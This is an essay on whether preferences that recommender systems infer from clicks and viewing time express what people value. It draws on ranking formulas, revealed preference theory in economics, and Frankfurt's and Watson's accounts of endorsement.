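# Whether preferences inferred from behavioural data express what people value

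## How a recommender infers preferences, and what it would take for them to be values

A recommender system is a program that selects a few items from a very large set to show a particular person, and decides what order to show them in. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, and choose what Netflix, Spotify and Amazon show their customers. Most learn chiefly from implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a platform logs without asking the person anything, such as clicks, watch time, scrolling and pauses. From these logs and those of similar users, the system attributes to each person a ranking of items, which is an inferred preference. Philosophers and the people who build these systems disagree about whether an inferred preference can express what a person values or only predicts what the person will do next.

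The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a user who scrolls down a feed, skips one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. The makers of both videos wanted to catch the user's eye, and only one succeeded. The platform will now probably show more videos like it. Brown lists six things that may have happened:

- The user generally enjoys videos of this kind and would like more of them.
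- The video was eye-catching, and the user has no preference between it and the one skipped.
- The video was eye-catching, but the user thinks such videos a waste of time and would rather see the kind skipped.
- The video was eye-catching, but the user thinks both kinds a waste of time and would rather see something else.
- The user was not watching at all, because a spouse had started talking.
- The user hate-watched the video and wants no more like it.

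A recommender's log may show only that a user watched a video for twelve seconds. Recommending similar videos would please a user who enjoyed it but go against the wishes of one who loathed it. If a spouse had interrupted, the recommendation would have no basis. Greene and Shmueli (2020) make the general point in *Beyond Our Behavior* that several different mental states could produce the same logged behaviour, so the log alone does not establish what the behaviour meant.

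### From a log to a ranking

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual design, drawing on company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that could plausibly interest the user. A ranking stage scores each candidate, and a re-ranking stage adjusts the order, for instance to avoid showing five posts in a row about the same news story.

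Candidate generation and ranking both depend on similarity. Greene and Shmueli (2019), in *How Personal Is Machine Learning Personalization?*, explain how a system represents a person as a feature vector, an array of numbers derived from measured behaviour. A vector of ten numbers places the person at a point in ten-dimensional space. The person's "nearest neighbours" are the users whose points lie closest. Collaborative filtering, the standard technique, recommends what the neighbours have consumed and the person has not. Age, location and social ties can also enter the comparison, but according to Brown, behavioural history matters most.

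Recommenders also measure similarity between items. Two videos may count as similar because both have "cooking" in the title, or because the same people watch both. According to Greene and Shmueli (2019), Instagram's Explore page used the second method. It built vectors from the sequence of accounts each user visited, on the assumption that people tend to look at several accounts on the same topic. It then sampled 500 posts from accounts close to the user's interests, narrowed them to 150 and then to 50, and predicted specific user actions for 25 of them.

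The twelve seconds therefore move the user's vector towards the vectors of people who also lingered on such videos, and those people's viewing supplies new candidates. This viewing time also enters the history from which a model predicts the user's behaviour. Engineers train that model on past engagement (measured interactions such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent) and judge it by how accurate its predictions are.

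Ranking turns the predictions into one number. For each candidate the model estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it or share it, and how long the user will look at it. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Some platforms call this formula a value model, although "value" there means the worth of showing an item and involves no theory of what anyone values. Thorburn and colleagues offer a simplified version, whose engagement terms Brown reproduces:

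Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time)

The weights and the predictions for the two posts in this table are illustrative. Each cell gives the prediction, followed by the points it contributes.

| | Like (×1) | Comment (×3) | Share (×10) | Viewing time (×4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 0.5 → 2.00 | 2.26 |
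| Post B | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.30 | 0.2 → 0.80 | 1.55 |

Post A ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like post B and also more likely to comment on it and share it. Viewing time accounts for 2.00 of A's 2.26 points. If an engineer lowered the weight on viewing time from 4 to 1.5, A would score 1.01 and B 1.05, so B would rank first even though the user's behaviour had not changed. The full formula also subtracts points for the probability that a post comes from a fake account, is low-quality news or is clickbait. At the illustrative clickbait weight of 10, an 8 per cent chance that A is clickbait would lower A's score by 0.8 points and put B ahead.

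What the system "infers" therefore depends largely on the choice of weights. Greene and Shmueli note that engineers set the weights on Instagram, and that these reflect the engineers' assumptions about what users intend. Thorburn and colleagues found that some companies instead fit the weights to each user, and some let an algorithm choose whatever weights best serve a single goal such as retention. Companies also revise weights when the interface changes, because a bigger like button, for example, would collect more likes, and each like would then mean less.

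### How current systems differ

The outline from 2022 still holds, but the components have changed. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in 2026. In the notes to the May release, X (2026) reports that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, processes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and uses that sequence to determine relevance. To find posts from accounts the user does not follow, the system uses one network to encode the user and their history as a vector and another to encode every post. It then retrieves the posts whose vectors best match the user's. The networks learn from engagement what makes two users alike, so engineers no longer have to decide this.

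The transformer predicts many more than four actions. The May notes list fifteen, including expanding a photo, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, counts about sixty. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026), X added its working weights on 13 August. A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Tapping "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 and reporting the post −234.

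Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act, so the weights alone don't show how much users care. Readers of the code soon claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a comment to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, and its large weight partly makes up for that rarity. Suppose a viewer has a 2 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 per cent chance of reporting it. The like then adds 0.01 to the score and the report subtracts a little under 0.005. The weights also change over time. According to Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 by early December, and the weight for "not interested" had gone to −55.72.

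Viewing time mattered much less under X's August weights than in the simplified formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the weight as 0.004 per predicted second, so twelve predicted seconds add 0.048, about as much as a one-in-ten chance of a like. If a unit of viewing time in the table is a minute, a comment is a reply and a share is the ordinary kind, which Antipov puts at 2, then Post B wins by 0.51 to 0.29 under these weights. The simplified formula ranked Post A first using the same forecasts about the same person.

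X adjusts the scores again after the sum. Each additional post by the same author loses part of its score but keeps at least a quarter of it, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep three quarters of theirs. X may also move one post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth place, and in a last step it spreads similar posts apart. These are general rules for the feed, so the final order on the screen is only partly a ranking that the system attributes to the user.

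Netflix has moved in a similar direction. According to AI Engineer's *Recommendation Systems*, a timeline of the field, the company described in March 2025 a single model that learns members' preferences from their histories and is used by several of its applications. *Content Relevance*, a blog essay, describes a 2026 Netflix system called GenRec that puts a member's history into words and uses a language model to help rank the catalogue by long-term value to the member. Long-term value is a different target from the next click, but Netflix still has to estimate it from some kind of data.

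Learned models make it harder to find out what a system has inferred about someone. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by an expert group convened at Georgetown University, asked platforms to disclose their input data and the weights in their value models. X has now disclosed much of this. But the weights only determine how much each prediction counts, while the basis for each prediction is in the parameters of a neural network. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann similarly complains that the transformer-based version of the code is less transparent than it looks, whereas earlier versions contained explicit measurements that outsiders could read.

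### Preference, value and moral identity

Someone prefers one option to another when they want it more. An inferred preference is also comparative, since it is a ranking of items. A value is something a person treats as worth wanting or as a reason for acting, not merely something they want. Someone can want to watch another episode at one in the morning but see nothing worthwhile in it, or treat honesty as a reason for acting even when they would much rather lie.

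Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, use a looser definition, common among designers, on which values are "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Both definitions make a value depend on how someone regards a thing, which no log records directly. But both leave open what it takes to regard something as important. A person may judge it important on reflection, or may give it time and care without ever forming that judgement. Much of the philosophical disagreement about inferred preferences is over which of these counts as valuing something.

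Moral identity is narrower, covering only the moral commitments and traits in a person's understanding of who they are. *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002), by the psychologists Karl Aquino and Americus Reed, introduced a widely used measure of it. Respondents read a list of nine traits, including caring, fair, generous and honest, and picture a person who has them. They then rate their agreement with ten statements. Five concern how central the traits are to the respondent's sense of self (internalization), and five concern how far the respondent displays them to others (symbolization). One of the symbolization statements is about the books and magazines the respondent reads, so the measure allows that what people read or watch can be connected to their moral identity. But respondents report that connection themselves, whereas a recommender has only data on what they read or watched.

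Greene and Shmueli argue in their 2019 paper that personalized scores can fail to reflect moral identity, because people explain their actions by citing beliefs, motives and intentions, and a feature vector contains none of these. Their 2020 paper adds an example from web search. One person searches for how to get a six-pack in thirty days and another for how to help end human suffering, and a standard scheme for classifying searches labels both as requests for information. Greene and Shmueli hold that the second search is inherently more meaningful. That seems too strong, since someone could type either in an idle moment, but when one search is more meaningful than the other, the scheme cannot record the difference.

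### Predicting, being evidence of, and expressing

Defenders and critics of recommenders often conflate three claims about logged behaviour: that it predicts what a person will do, that it is evidence of what the person values, and that it expresses what the person values. These claims need different support, and any of them can be true when another is false.

Prediction is the easiest to test, because engineers can compare a forecast with the next day's log. The forecast that Brown's user will stop again at a similar video may be correct whether the user enjoys such videos or hates them. Good forecasts can also look more impressive than they are. Greene and Shmueli discuss an experiment by Yeomans and colleagues (2019) in which a simple collaborative filter predicted people's ratings of jokes better than their friends and spouses did. But the researchers had chosen the twelve jokes beforehand,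 so they had already done the harder work of finding jokes that these people might like.

Behaviour is evidence of a value when people who hold the value are more likely to behave that way than people who do not. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, so two actions that are equally easy to log can differ greatly in how much they show. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in five thinks a certain kind of video is worth their time, and that 60 per cent of those users pause on an eye-catching example, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. A pause then raises the probability that a user values such videos from 20 per cent to about 23. Suppose also that 10 per cent of the users who value such videos copy the link, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. A copied link then raises the probability from 20 per cent to about 71.

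A system can also predict people's actions accurately and still mislead about their values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the model predicting replies had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger, because angry replies led to more of the same. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces his post. The error was treating a likely reply as a sign that the person would be glad to see the post; nothing in Bier's account suggests that the predictions themselves were wrong. X responded by giving replies much more weight when the post comes from a friend, presumably because a reply to a friend is better evidence of something the user cares about.

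Behaviour can correlate with a value without expressing it. An act expresses a value when the value shows in the act, as part of how the person holds it. In recommenders, the gap between evidence of a value and expression of it is unusually wide because so much of what they infer comes from other people. A system might conclude from the logs of someone's nearest neighbours that this person cares about animal welfare, before the person has looked at a single item on the subject. Even if the conclusion is correct and the evidence good, the person has expressed nothing about animals, having done nothing that concerns them. An act can also express a value while giving a recommender little evidence of it. Someone who thinks for a month and then deletes the app, or gives once to a cause and never again, may be acting on a deeply held value. Such an act is nearly useless to a model that learns from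 regularities, and Greene and Shmueli observe that these systems treat unpredictable behaviour as noise.

What it takes for behaviour to reveal a value depends on what values are, and there are four main views. The first is that choice reveals preference, so what people pick when they have alternatives is the best, and perhaps the only, guide to what they want. The second is that a person's values are what they endorse, meaning what they approve of on reflection and stand behind. On the third, more demanding view, the person must also be able to claim the value as their own, under a description they accept. The fourth is that conduct shows what people value whether or not they endorse it, so someone's habits of attention and care can reveal a value they would sincerely deny having.

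## The view that choices reveal preferences

Suppose a viewer keeps saying they want to watch more documentaries but picks a comedy every evening, even though documentaries are available. Many economists would give more weight to the viewer's revealed preference for comedies than to their stated preference for documentaries. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from someone's choice of one option when another was available, and a stated preference is one that the person reports.

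Recommender research adopted much of this thinking. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the field's main accuracy measures, such as click-through rate, come from revealed preferences, with users' behaviour taken as the ground truth about their satisfaction. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, describe the usual task of finding the best items for a user as "conceptually close to revealed preference". The economist Hal Varian worked in both fields. In 1982 he published methods for testing whether people's purchases fit revealed preference theory. According to a note from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, the name "recommender systems" comes from a 1997 journal section he edited with Paul Resnick.

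### What purchases can show

The American economist Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory in 1938. At the time, economists explained what people bought by the utility they got from it, but nobody knew how to measure utility. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson aimed at "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" by working from observable choices alone.

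His central condition is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that a person who buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B never buys B when they could afford A. Checking it requires only data on prices, budgets and purchases.

Take a shopper who buys loaves of bread and bottles of milk, and write (3, 1) for three loaves and one bottle.

| | Price of a loaf | Price of a bottle | Money to spend | Cost of (3, 1) | Cost of (1, 2) | Shopper buys |
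|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | (3, 1) |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | (1, 2) |

On both days the shopper could afford either basket, and they made opposite choices. Indifference between the baskets can't explain this if the shopper would rather have more than less. On Monday, (1, 2) would have left one coin over, enough for a second loaf, so the shopper could have bought (2, 2), which is better than (1, 2). They chose (3, 1) instead, so they must have strictly preferred it to (1, 2). Tuesday's purchase contradicts that, so no stable preference fits both days. Either the shopper's tastes changed overnight or something else drove one of the purchases.

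The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so with three or more goods a shopper can satisfy it and still choose in a cycle, taking A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out these longer cycles too, and showed that the resulting theory has the same implications for demand as the utility theory Samuelson had wanted to replace. Beck notes the irony that a programme meant to get rid of utility produced the tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

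Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 made those tools usable on real data, which always consist of a finite list of purchases. Afriat proved that a list could have come from someone maximising a stable utility function exactly when each purchase can have a utility number U and a positive number λ (roughly, what an extra coin was worth to the buyer that day) such that, for every pair of purchases A and B:

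U(A) ≤ U(B) + λ(B) × (cost of A − cost of B, both at B's prices)

At Monday's prices, Tuesday's basket costs one coin less than Monday's, so its utility must be lower by at least λ(Monday). At Tuesday's prices, the two baskets cost the same, so Monday's basket cannot have a higher utility than Tuesday's. No numbers satisfy both conditions. If the shopper had instead bought five loaves and no milk on Tuesday, utilities of 1 for Monday and 2 for Tuesday would work, with both λs set to 1. From these numbers, Afriat's method would build a utility function that amounts to counting items, so the purchases would fit a shopper who wants as many items as possible and does not care which.

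Shoppers with different preferences could have made the same purchases, since the theorem guarantees that some utility function matches the data but does not single one out. A list of purchases can also pass too easily, because no two purchases can conflict if the shopper could never have afforded one day's basket on another day. Still, a consistent record lets an economist fit a utility function to a person's past choices and forecast what they will choose from new sets of options. Engineers use logs for much the same purpose.

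### A summary of choices or a state of mind

Economists who say that choice reveals preference may hold either of two views, usually called behaviourism and mentalism. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourists as holding that preferences are "nothing but constructs re-describing people's behaviour". Mentalists hold that preferences are real states of people's minds, which scientists infer from behaviour much as they infer electrons from their effects. A mentalist can therefore say that a choice gave a misleading impression of what someone preferred, whereas a behaviourist can say only that it did not fit the person's other choices.

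Beck explains that behaviourism about preferences concerns only the technical term "preference" in economic models. A behaviourist economist who tells a waiter "I prefer red wine" can still mean something about their own mind.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the most uncompromising defence of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes them as writing that "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". They also define welfare by choice, so that one option is better than another for a person if and only if the person would choose it. They argue that economists can ignore psychology because a psychological theory either leads to new predictions about choices, which choice data can test, or adds nothing to economics.

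This is reasonable advice on method, because economists have plenty of choice data and little access to minds. Schipper objects to the definition of welfare. If a black box selects x over y, Gul and Pesendorfer's definition implies that whatever is inside has increased its welfare, even if it turns out to be a machine. Schipper proves that a machine could reproduce any human being's choices from a finite set of options, so choice data alone can never establish that the chooser is someone whose welfare counts. Gul and Pesendorfer allow other evidence to inspire a theory, but the assumption that the chooser is a person affects what the theory's results mean, and it cannot be inferred from the choices. Platforms face a practical version of this problem with bot accounts, because preferences can be inferred from their logs as readily as from anyone else's.

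The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends behaviourism on more moderate grounds. In an example that Beck discusses, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. To give her one consistent ranking, an economist has to describe her options in fine detail, such as coffee on a quiet day or tea before a meeting. Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes towards options described so finely. The woman likes a taste and wants to be calm, and the detailed ranking is the economist's summary of what she does. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends attributing preferences only to capture people's choices, and then asking separately which mental states explain those choices. She expects the explanation usually to be a view about some aspect of an option, and only rarely a verdict on the whole option.

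Thoma also thinks that behaviourism lets economists stay out of disputes about how people decide and apply one theory to people who decide in different ways. Beck replies that functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role and leave open what plays that role, get the same benefits. He also describes an observer who sees the woman only on days without meetings. A ranking that always puts coffee above tea fits every choice the observer sees, but it is wrong about how she decides and will fail on the day of her next meeting. Anyone working from logs can face the same problem. For example, a recommender may have data on someone only from late at night, when they are tired.

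A behaviourist can answer that the pattern includes what the woman would choose on other days. But then her observed choices are only a sample of it, and the observer has to infer the rest, so behaviourism no longer avoids the need for inference.

Critics also complain that behaviourists cannot explain anything. If preferring coffee just is choosing it, then "she chose coffee because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, rejects the view of explanation behind this complaint. On a unificationist view, scientists explain facts by bringing many of them under a few general patterns, so a utility function that covers a thousand purchases can explain them without causing them. That may be enough for a study of demand. It helps less when a platform's engineers believe that a user watched a video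 because she likes such videos, since that is a claim about what caused one person's action.

### The case against second-guessing people

Revealed preference also has a moral defence. Many welfare economists think they should judge a policy by what the people affected want or think is good for them, not by the economists' own ideas of the good life. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, distinguishes two kinds of reason for this. The first concerns wellbeing. A good life may consist in getting what one wants, or people's own attitudes may be the best available evidence of what is good for them. The second is respect for autonomy, which can require deference even to someone who is mistaken about their own good. Showing people more of what they pick at least avoids replacing their taste with an engineer's, as happens when an engineer pushes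 celebrity gossip down the feed in the belief that users deserve better.

Deference to people is a reason to respect their survey answers as well as their choices, since both are their own. Favouring choices requires the further premise that they are more reliable. Telling a researcher that one loves documentaries is easy and may make a good impression, whereas watching one takes up an evening. People also misremember what they enjoyed. These are good reasons to check what people say against what they do, but they would justify ignoring what people say only if behaviour were free of distortions of its own.

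Choices do not always reveal preferences. People in a cafeteria choose differently depending on where the food stands in the line, although hardly anyone cares about its position. Some economists respond by trying to correct for such biases and recover people's "latent" preferences. Thoma sees a dilemma in this approach. It is implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently already has a perfectly consistent ranking in their head. But if the latent ranking is only what the person would want under better conditions, it may have little to do with what they want now. For example, someone might lose all desire to read and learn if they already knew everything, but we couldn't infer from that whether they want to read today.

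Thoma defends a different method, from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The analyst first discards clear mistakes, such as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pie because they believe it contains meat. Among the remaining choices, one option ranks above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If a customer never takes liquorice, wherever it is displayed, the analyst ranks the other snacks above it. If the customer's choice between chocolate and bananas depends on their position, the analyst leaves the two unranked.

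This version of the theory suits feeds better than the others because it allows for the effects of screen position. But a single reversal leaves a comparison open, and over several thousand screens a user will reverse almost any comparison at least once, so little of the ranking would survive. A recommender still has to put the items in some order, so its engineers would need another rule for the open comparisons. An analyst would also need evidence beyond the choice itself to exclude the vegetarian's mistake, because that requires knowing what the vegetarian believed.

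### Asking people, and acting on principle

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued against relying only on choice data. He thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning about preferences through introspection and conversation, and had played down the difficulty of inferring them from behaviour. People find out what they want partly by thinking about it, and what others want partly by talking to them. For example, a researcher could probably find out why Étienne Brown's user stopped on a video for twelve seconds by asking them a single question.

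Gul and Pesendorfer would reply that if the answer matters, it will show up in later choices. Sometimes it will, but the later choices may be just as ambiguous. If someone hate-watches ten videos in a row, a platform that waits for clearer choices will keep serving videos the user loathes. Mentalists can accept both choices and answers as evidence, and weigh each by how reliable it is in the case at hand.

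In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen examined the link between choice and a person's own welfare. If you act to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, Sen calls your motive sympathy, since your own welfare is at stake. He calls it commitment if you act because you think torture is wrong, even though hearing about it does not make you feel worse. Sen defines commitment as choosing an option that you expect to leave you worse off than another available option would. Choices made from commitment therefore do not show what benefits the person who makes them.

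Someone might watch a forty-minute report on a famine to the end because they believe they ought to know about it, and dislike every minute. Their viewing would express a value about as clearly as viewing can. An engineer who inferred enjoyment from the long watch time would be wrong, and a feed that then filled the person's evenings with similar reports would be based on that mistake.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman fits commitment into the theory by arguing that preferences in economics are "total subjective comparative evaluations", rankings that take in everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including duties. The famine viewer therefore does prefer the report. Hausman's definition keeps preference linked to choice but not to personal benefit, because a total ranking mixes what a person wants for themselves with what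 they think they owe to others. Sen had objected to this use of a single ordering, which requires a person's interests, moral views and actual choices to coincide.

### What people believe they are choosing

Hausman himself criticizes revealed preference theory, mainly because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice alone. Beck repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would wrongly expect Sam to do it again. Similarly, a person who taps a clickbait headline promising a cure for back pain has shown some interest in a cure, but none in the advertisement that opens.

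Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the objection. She concedes that economists have to consider some mental states when they describe the options, but argues that preferences can still be patterns of choice among options described this way. According to Beck, her description of an option must fit what the person believes about it and include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. On this account, Sam chose something that looked like avocado cream, and that choice reveals nothing about Sam's preferences regarding wasabi.

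Beck objects that the features that would change someone's choice are just the ones they care about, so Thoma still relies on motives but calls them something else. Thoma could fairly answer that an observer needs no theory of motives to find out which features matter, and can do so by varying them and watching what the person chooses. But she and her critics agree that the observer must know what the person took the options to be. This is the point that matters for recommenders, because a click log identifies the video that played, which may be quite different from the one the user expected.

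Hausman also observes that people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin give the example of a person who has to divide some money with a friend and always splits it equally, because they could not bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing. Secretly, they wish somebody else would make the decision and give them all the money. Their choices would never reveal this wish, however often they were asked to divide money. In the same way, a person's choices within a feed show at most how they rank what is in it. They may pick the best of twenty videos every night and still wish that the feed worked differently, or that they had never installed the app.

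### What a feed supplies

An observer can infer a preference from a choice only if the observer knows what the options were, the chooser noticed them, and the chooser selected one. A shopper's choice from a shelf with clear prices comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions.

Platforms log what they display, so when a user clicks one of twelve thumbnails, the engineers know what the other eleven were. But the user could also have searched for something else, closed the app or gone to bed, and when a user leaves, the log usually just stops. The platform also selected the twelve, from a catalogue of perhaps millions. The click is evidence that the user preferred that item to the others on the screen. A full-screen video feed doesn't provide even this comparison, because the user sees one video at a time and can either stay or swipe to something unknown. Staying shows at most that they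 would rather see a few more seconds of this video than take a chance on the next.

It is harder to establish whether the user noticed the options. A user who never looked at a thumbnail at the bottom of the screen did not reject it. Engineers can shuffle the order for a sample of users and measure how much position matters on average, but they still won't know what a particular user saw on a given evening.

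Logs also mix choices with behaviour that may involve no choice. Searching for a title is a choice, and copying a link or tapping "not interested" usually is too. A twelve-second pause may or may not be one. When the next episode plays automatically in an empty room, nobody has made a choice. A ranking formula can add predicted clicks and predicted viewing time into one score, which does not separate choices from other behaviour.

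A log also doesn't always correspond to one person. Milano and colleagues note that a family may share a Netflix account and that one person may have several. If a parent picks thrillers over cartoons and a child does the opposite, their shared account violates the weak axiom of revealed preference even though each of them is consistent.

Samuelson's test is also difficult to apply to a feed. Shoppers buy bread every week, but people seldom watch the same clip twice, and feeds mostly show new ones. If every video appears only once, no user faces the same pair again, so the log cannot violate the weak axiom and passing the test is no evidence of consistent preferences. For the test to be informative, an engineer has to group videos into kinds. A user who picks cooking over news on Monday and news over cooking on Tuesday then looks inconsistent, unless the engineer adds a separate kind for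 news on a day when something important has happened. The same problem arose with Thoma's coffee drinker, and in a feed the engineers or the models they train determine how finely to divide the options. The user may also really be inconsistent, acting on conflicting preferences at different times, or the feed may have changed what they want.

The last difference is in forecasting. An economist who fits a utility function to someone's purchases uses it to predict that person's next choices. A collaborative filter fills the gaps in one person's record with other people's choices. Its ranking of a film the user has never come across may be an excellent forecast, but the user has made no choice that reveals that ranking.

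Some logged actions do reveal preferences. When a user clicks one of several items that they could see and correctly understood, it is fair to infer that they preferred it to the others at that moment. But that preference covers far less than the ranking that a recommender attributes to the user.

### From preference to welfare, and to value

According to Khosrowi and Beck's *Like It or Not* (2026), the dominant story in the literature is that a recommender estimates what users prefer and uses the estimate to find items that are good for them. They point out that this is a moral justification, which ranks outcomes by people's welfare and measures welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied. They argue that the justification is defective because recommender researchers have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and instead allude to old economic theories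 that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted. Khosrowi and Beck doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they sketch a research programme to put the field on better foundations.

The two readings of revealed preference help to explain how such a gap could go unnoticed. Gul and Pesendorfer define "better off" in terms of choice, so it is true by definition that people are better off with what they choose. A platform cannot justify itself this way, because the same would be true of a slot machine. If preferences are states of mind, the claim that satisfying them makes people better off is substantive and needs an argument. Hausman thinks preferences are evidence of welfare when people are seeking their own benefit and are good judges of it. The famine viewer fails the first condition, and the person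 who tapped on the back-pain headline fails the second. The justification seems convincing when someone combines the certainty of the behaviourist definition with the moral weight of the mentalist one.

A company could reply that it never promised to improve anyone's welfare and only wants customers to come back. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism would then not apply to the company, but it also could not claim credit for giving people what is good for them.

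Even when choices do reveal a preference, the preference may not reveal what the person values. Suppose that a user who understands both options picks a documentary about glaciers over a quiz show, and makes the same choice on many other evenings. The user prefers such documentaries to quiz shows, but this may be because they think it important to understand the climate, find ice soothing, or want something to talk about with a colleague. People with quite different values can share the same ranking. If Hausman is right that the ranking takes in everything relevant to the choice, then it reflects the person's values along with their moods, cravings and habits, and does not separate the values from the rest.

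Prices might help economists infer what people value. Someone who keeps buying free-range eggs as they become more expensive shows how much they will give up for them, which seems to indicate how much they care. Video feeds offer little evidence of this kind, since every video takes the same swipe. Even where prices vary, they don't separate values from cravings. A smoker who hates smoking will also keep buying cigarettes as the price rises, and by every test in the theory has a strong and consistent preference for them. Sen suggested in *Rational Fools* that people also rank their own preference rankings, so this smoker might rank a life without the craving above their current one. The smoker can't buy that life, so their purchases don't reveal the wish for it.

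## The view that values are what a person endorses on reflection

The unhappy smoker's wish to be free of the craving is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that such desires are central to being a person. Other philosophers have since used his account, or rivals to it, to explain what valuing something is. If values are what a person endorses, someone can pursue a thing every day without valuing it.

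### Three addicts

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire. People usually have several at once, and he uses "will" for the one that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire about which first-order desires to have, and it need not concern the will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand the patients better, but has no wish to take it. In the more important cases, a person wants a particular desire to move them to act, as when someone wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on their work. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. He uses "wanton" for a creature that has desires but does not care which one moves it to act. Animals and small children are wantons, and adults can be too, some of the time.

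He illustrates this with three addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their cravings. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but wants to act on the desire to abstain. When they take the drug, they act on a desire they have disowned, and can intelligibly say that the force moving them is not their own. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The wanton addict may feel torn in the same way as the unwilling one, but has no preference about which desire prevails.

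A record of doses would be the same for all three. If what people value depends on which desires they endorse, no such record can show whether these people value the drug, however long and accurate it is. A viewing log has the same limitation. Three people may watch the same clips for the same number of seconds every night, one gladly, one with self-reproach and one without giving it any thought.

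But Frankfurt's addicts differ in some of their behaviour. He describes the unwilling addict as struggling desperately and trying everything that might help. A log that also covered visits to clinics and supplies thrown away would usually distinguish this addict from the other two. However, an unwilling addict who has stopped struggling may leave the same record as a wanton one, and so may a willing addict whose craving never fades, since he has no occasion to revive it. Frankfurt's account therefore implies that behaviour cannot guarantee a conclusion about what a person endorses, but it leaves open that behaviour can be evidence of it.

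Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, and his account needs an addition before it can serve as a theory of values. He allows that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought, and says that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. A person may therefore side with a desire without thinking its object worthwhile.

### What endorsing consists in

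Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), begins by distinguishing wanting from valuing. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. More often, people see some good in a thing but want it more than they value it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

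On this view, people can value something for the pleasure it gives. Watson points out that people value eating partly because they get hungry and enjoy food, and would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced their meals. Someone may likewise think an hour of silly videos is worthwhile during a hard week because the videos make them laugh. An engineer who assumed that people value documentaries but merely want comedies would be misapplying the distinction.

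Watson also notes that some desires colour a person's judgement only while they last. A viewer halfway through a run of clips may sincerely call them worth watching, despite having thought otherwise an hour earlier and soon thinking so again. On Watson's account, the cooler judgement is the better guide to what the viewer values, so the timing of a platform's questions affects how well the answers reflect those values.

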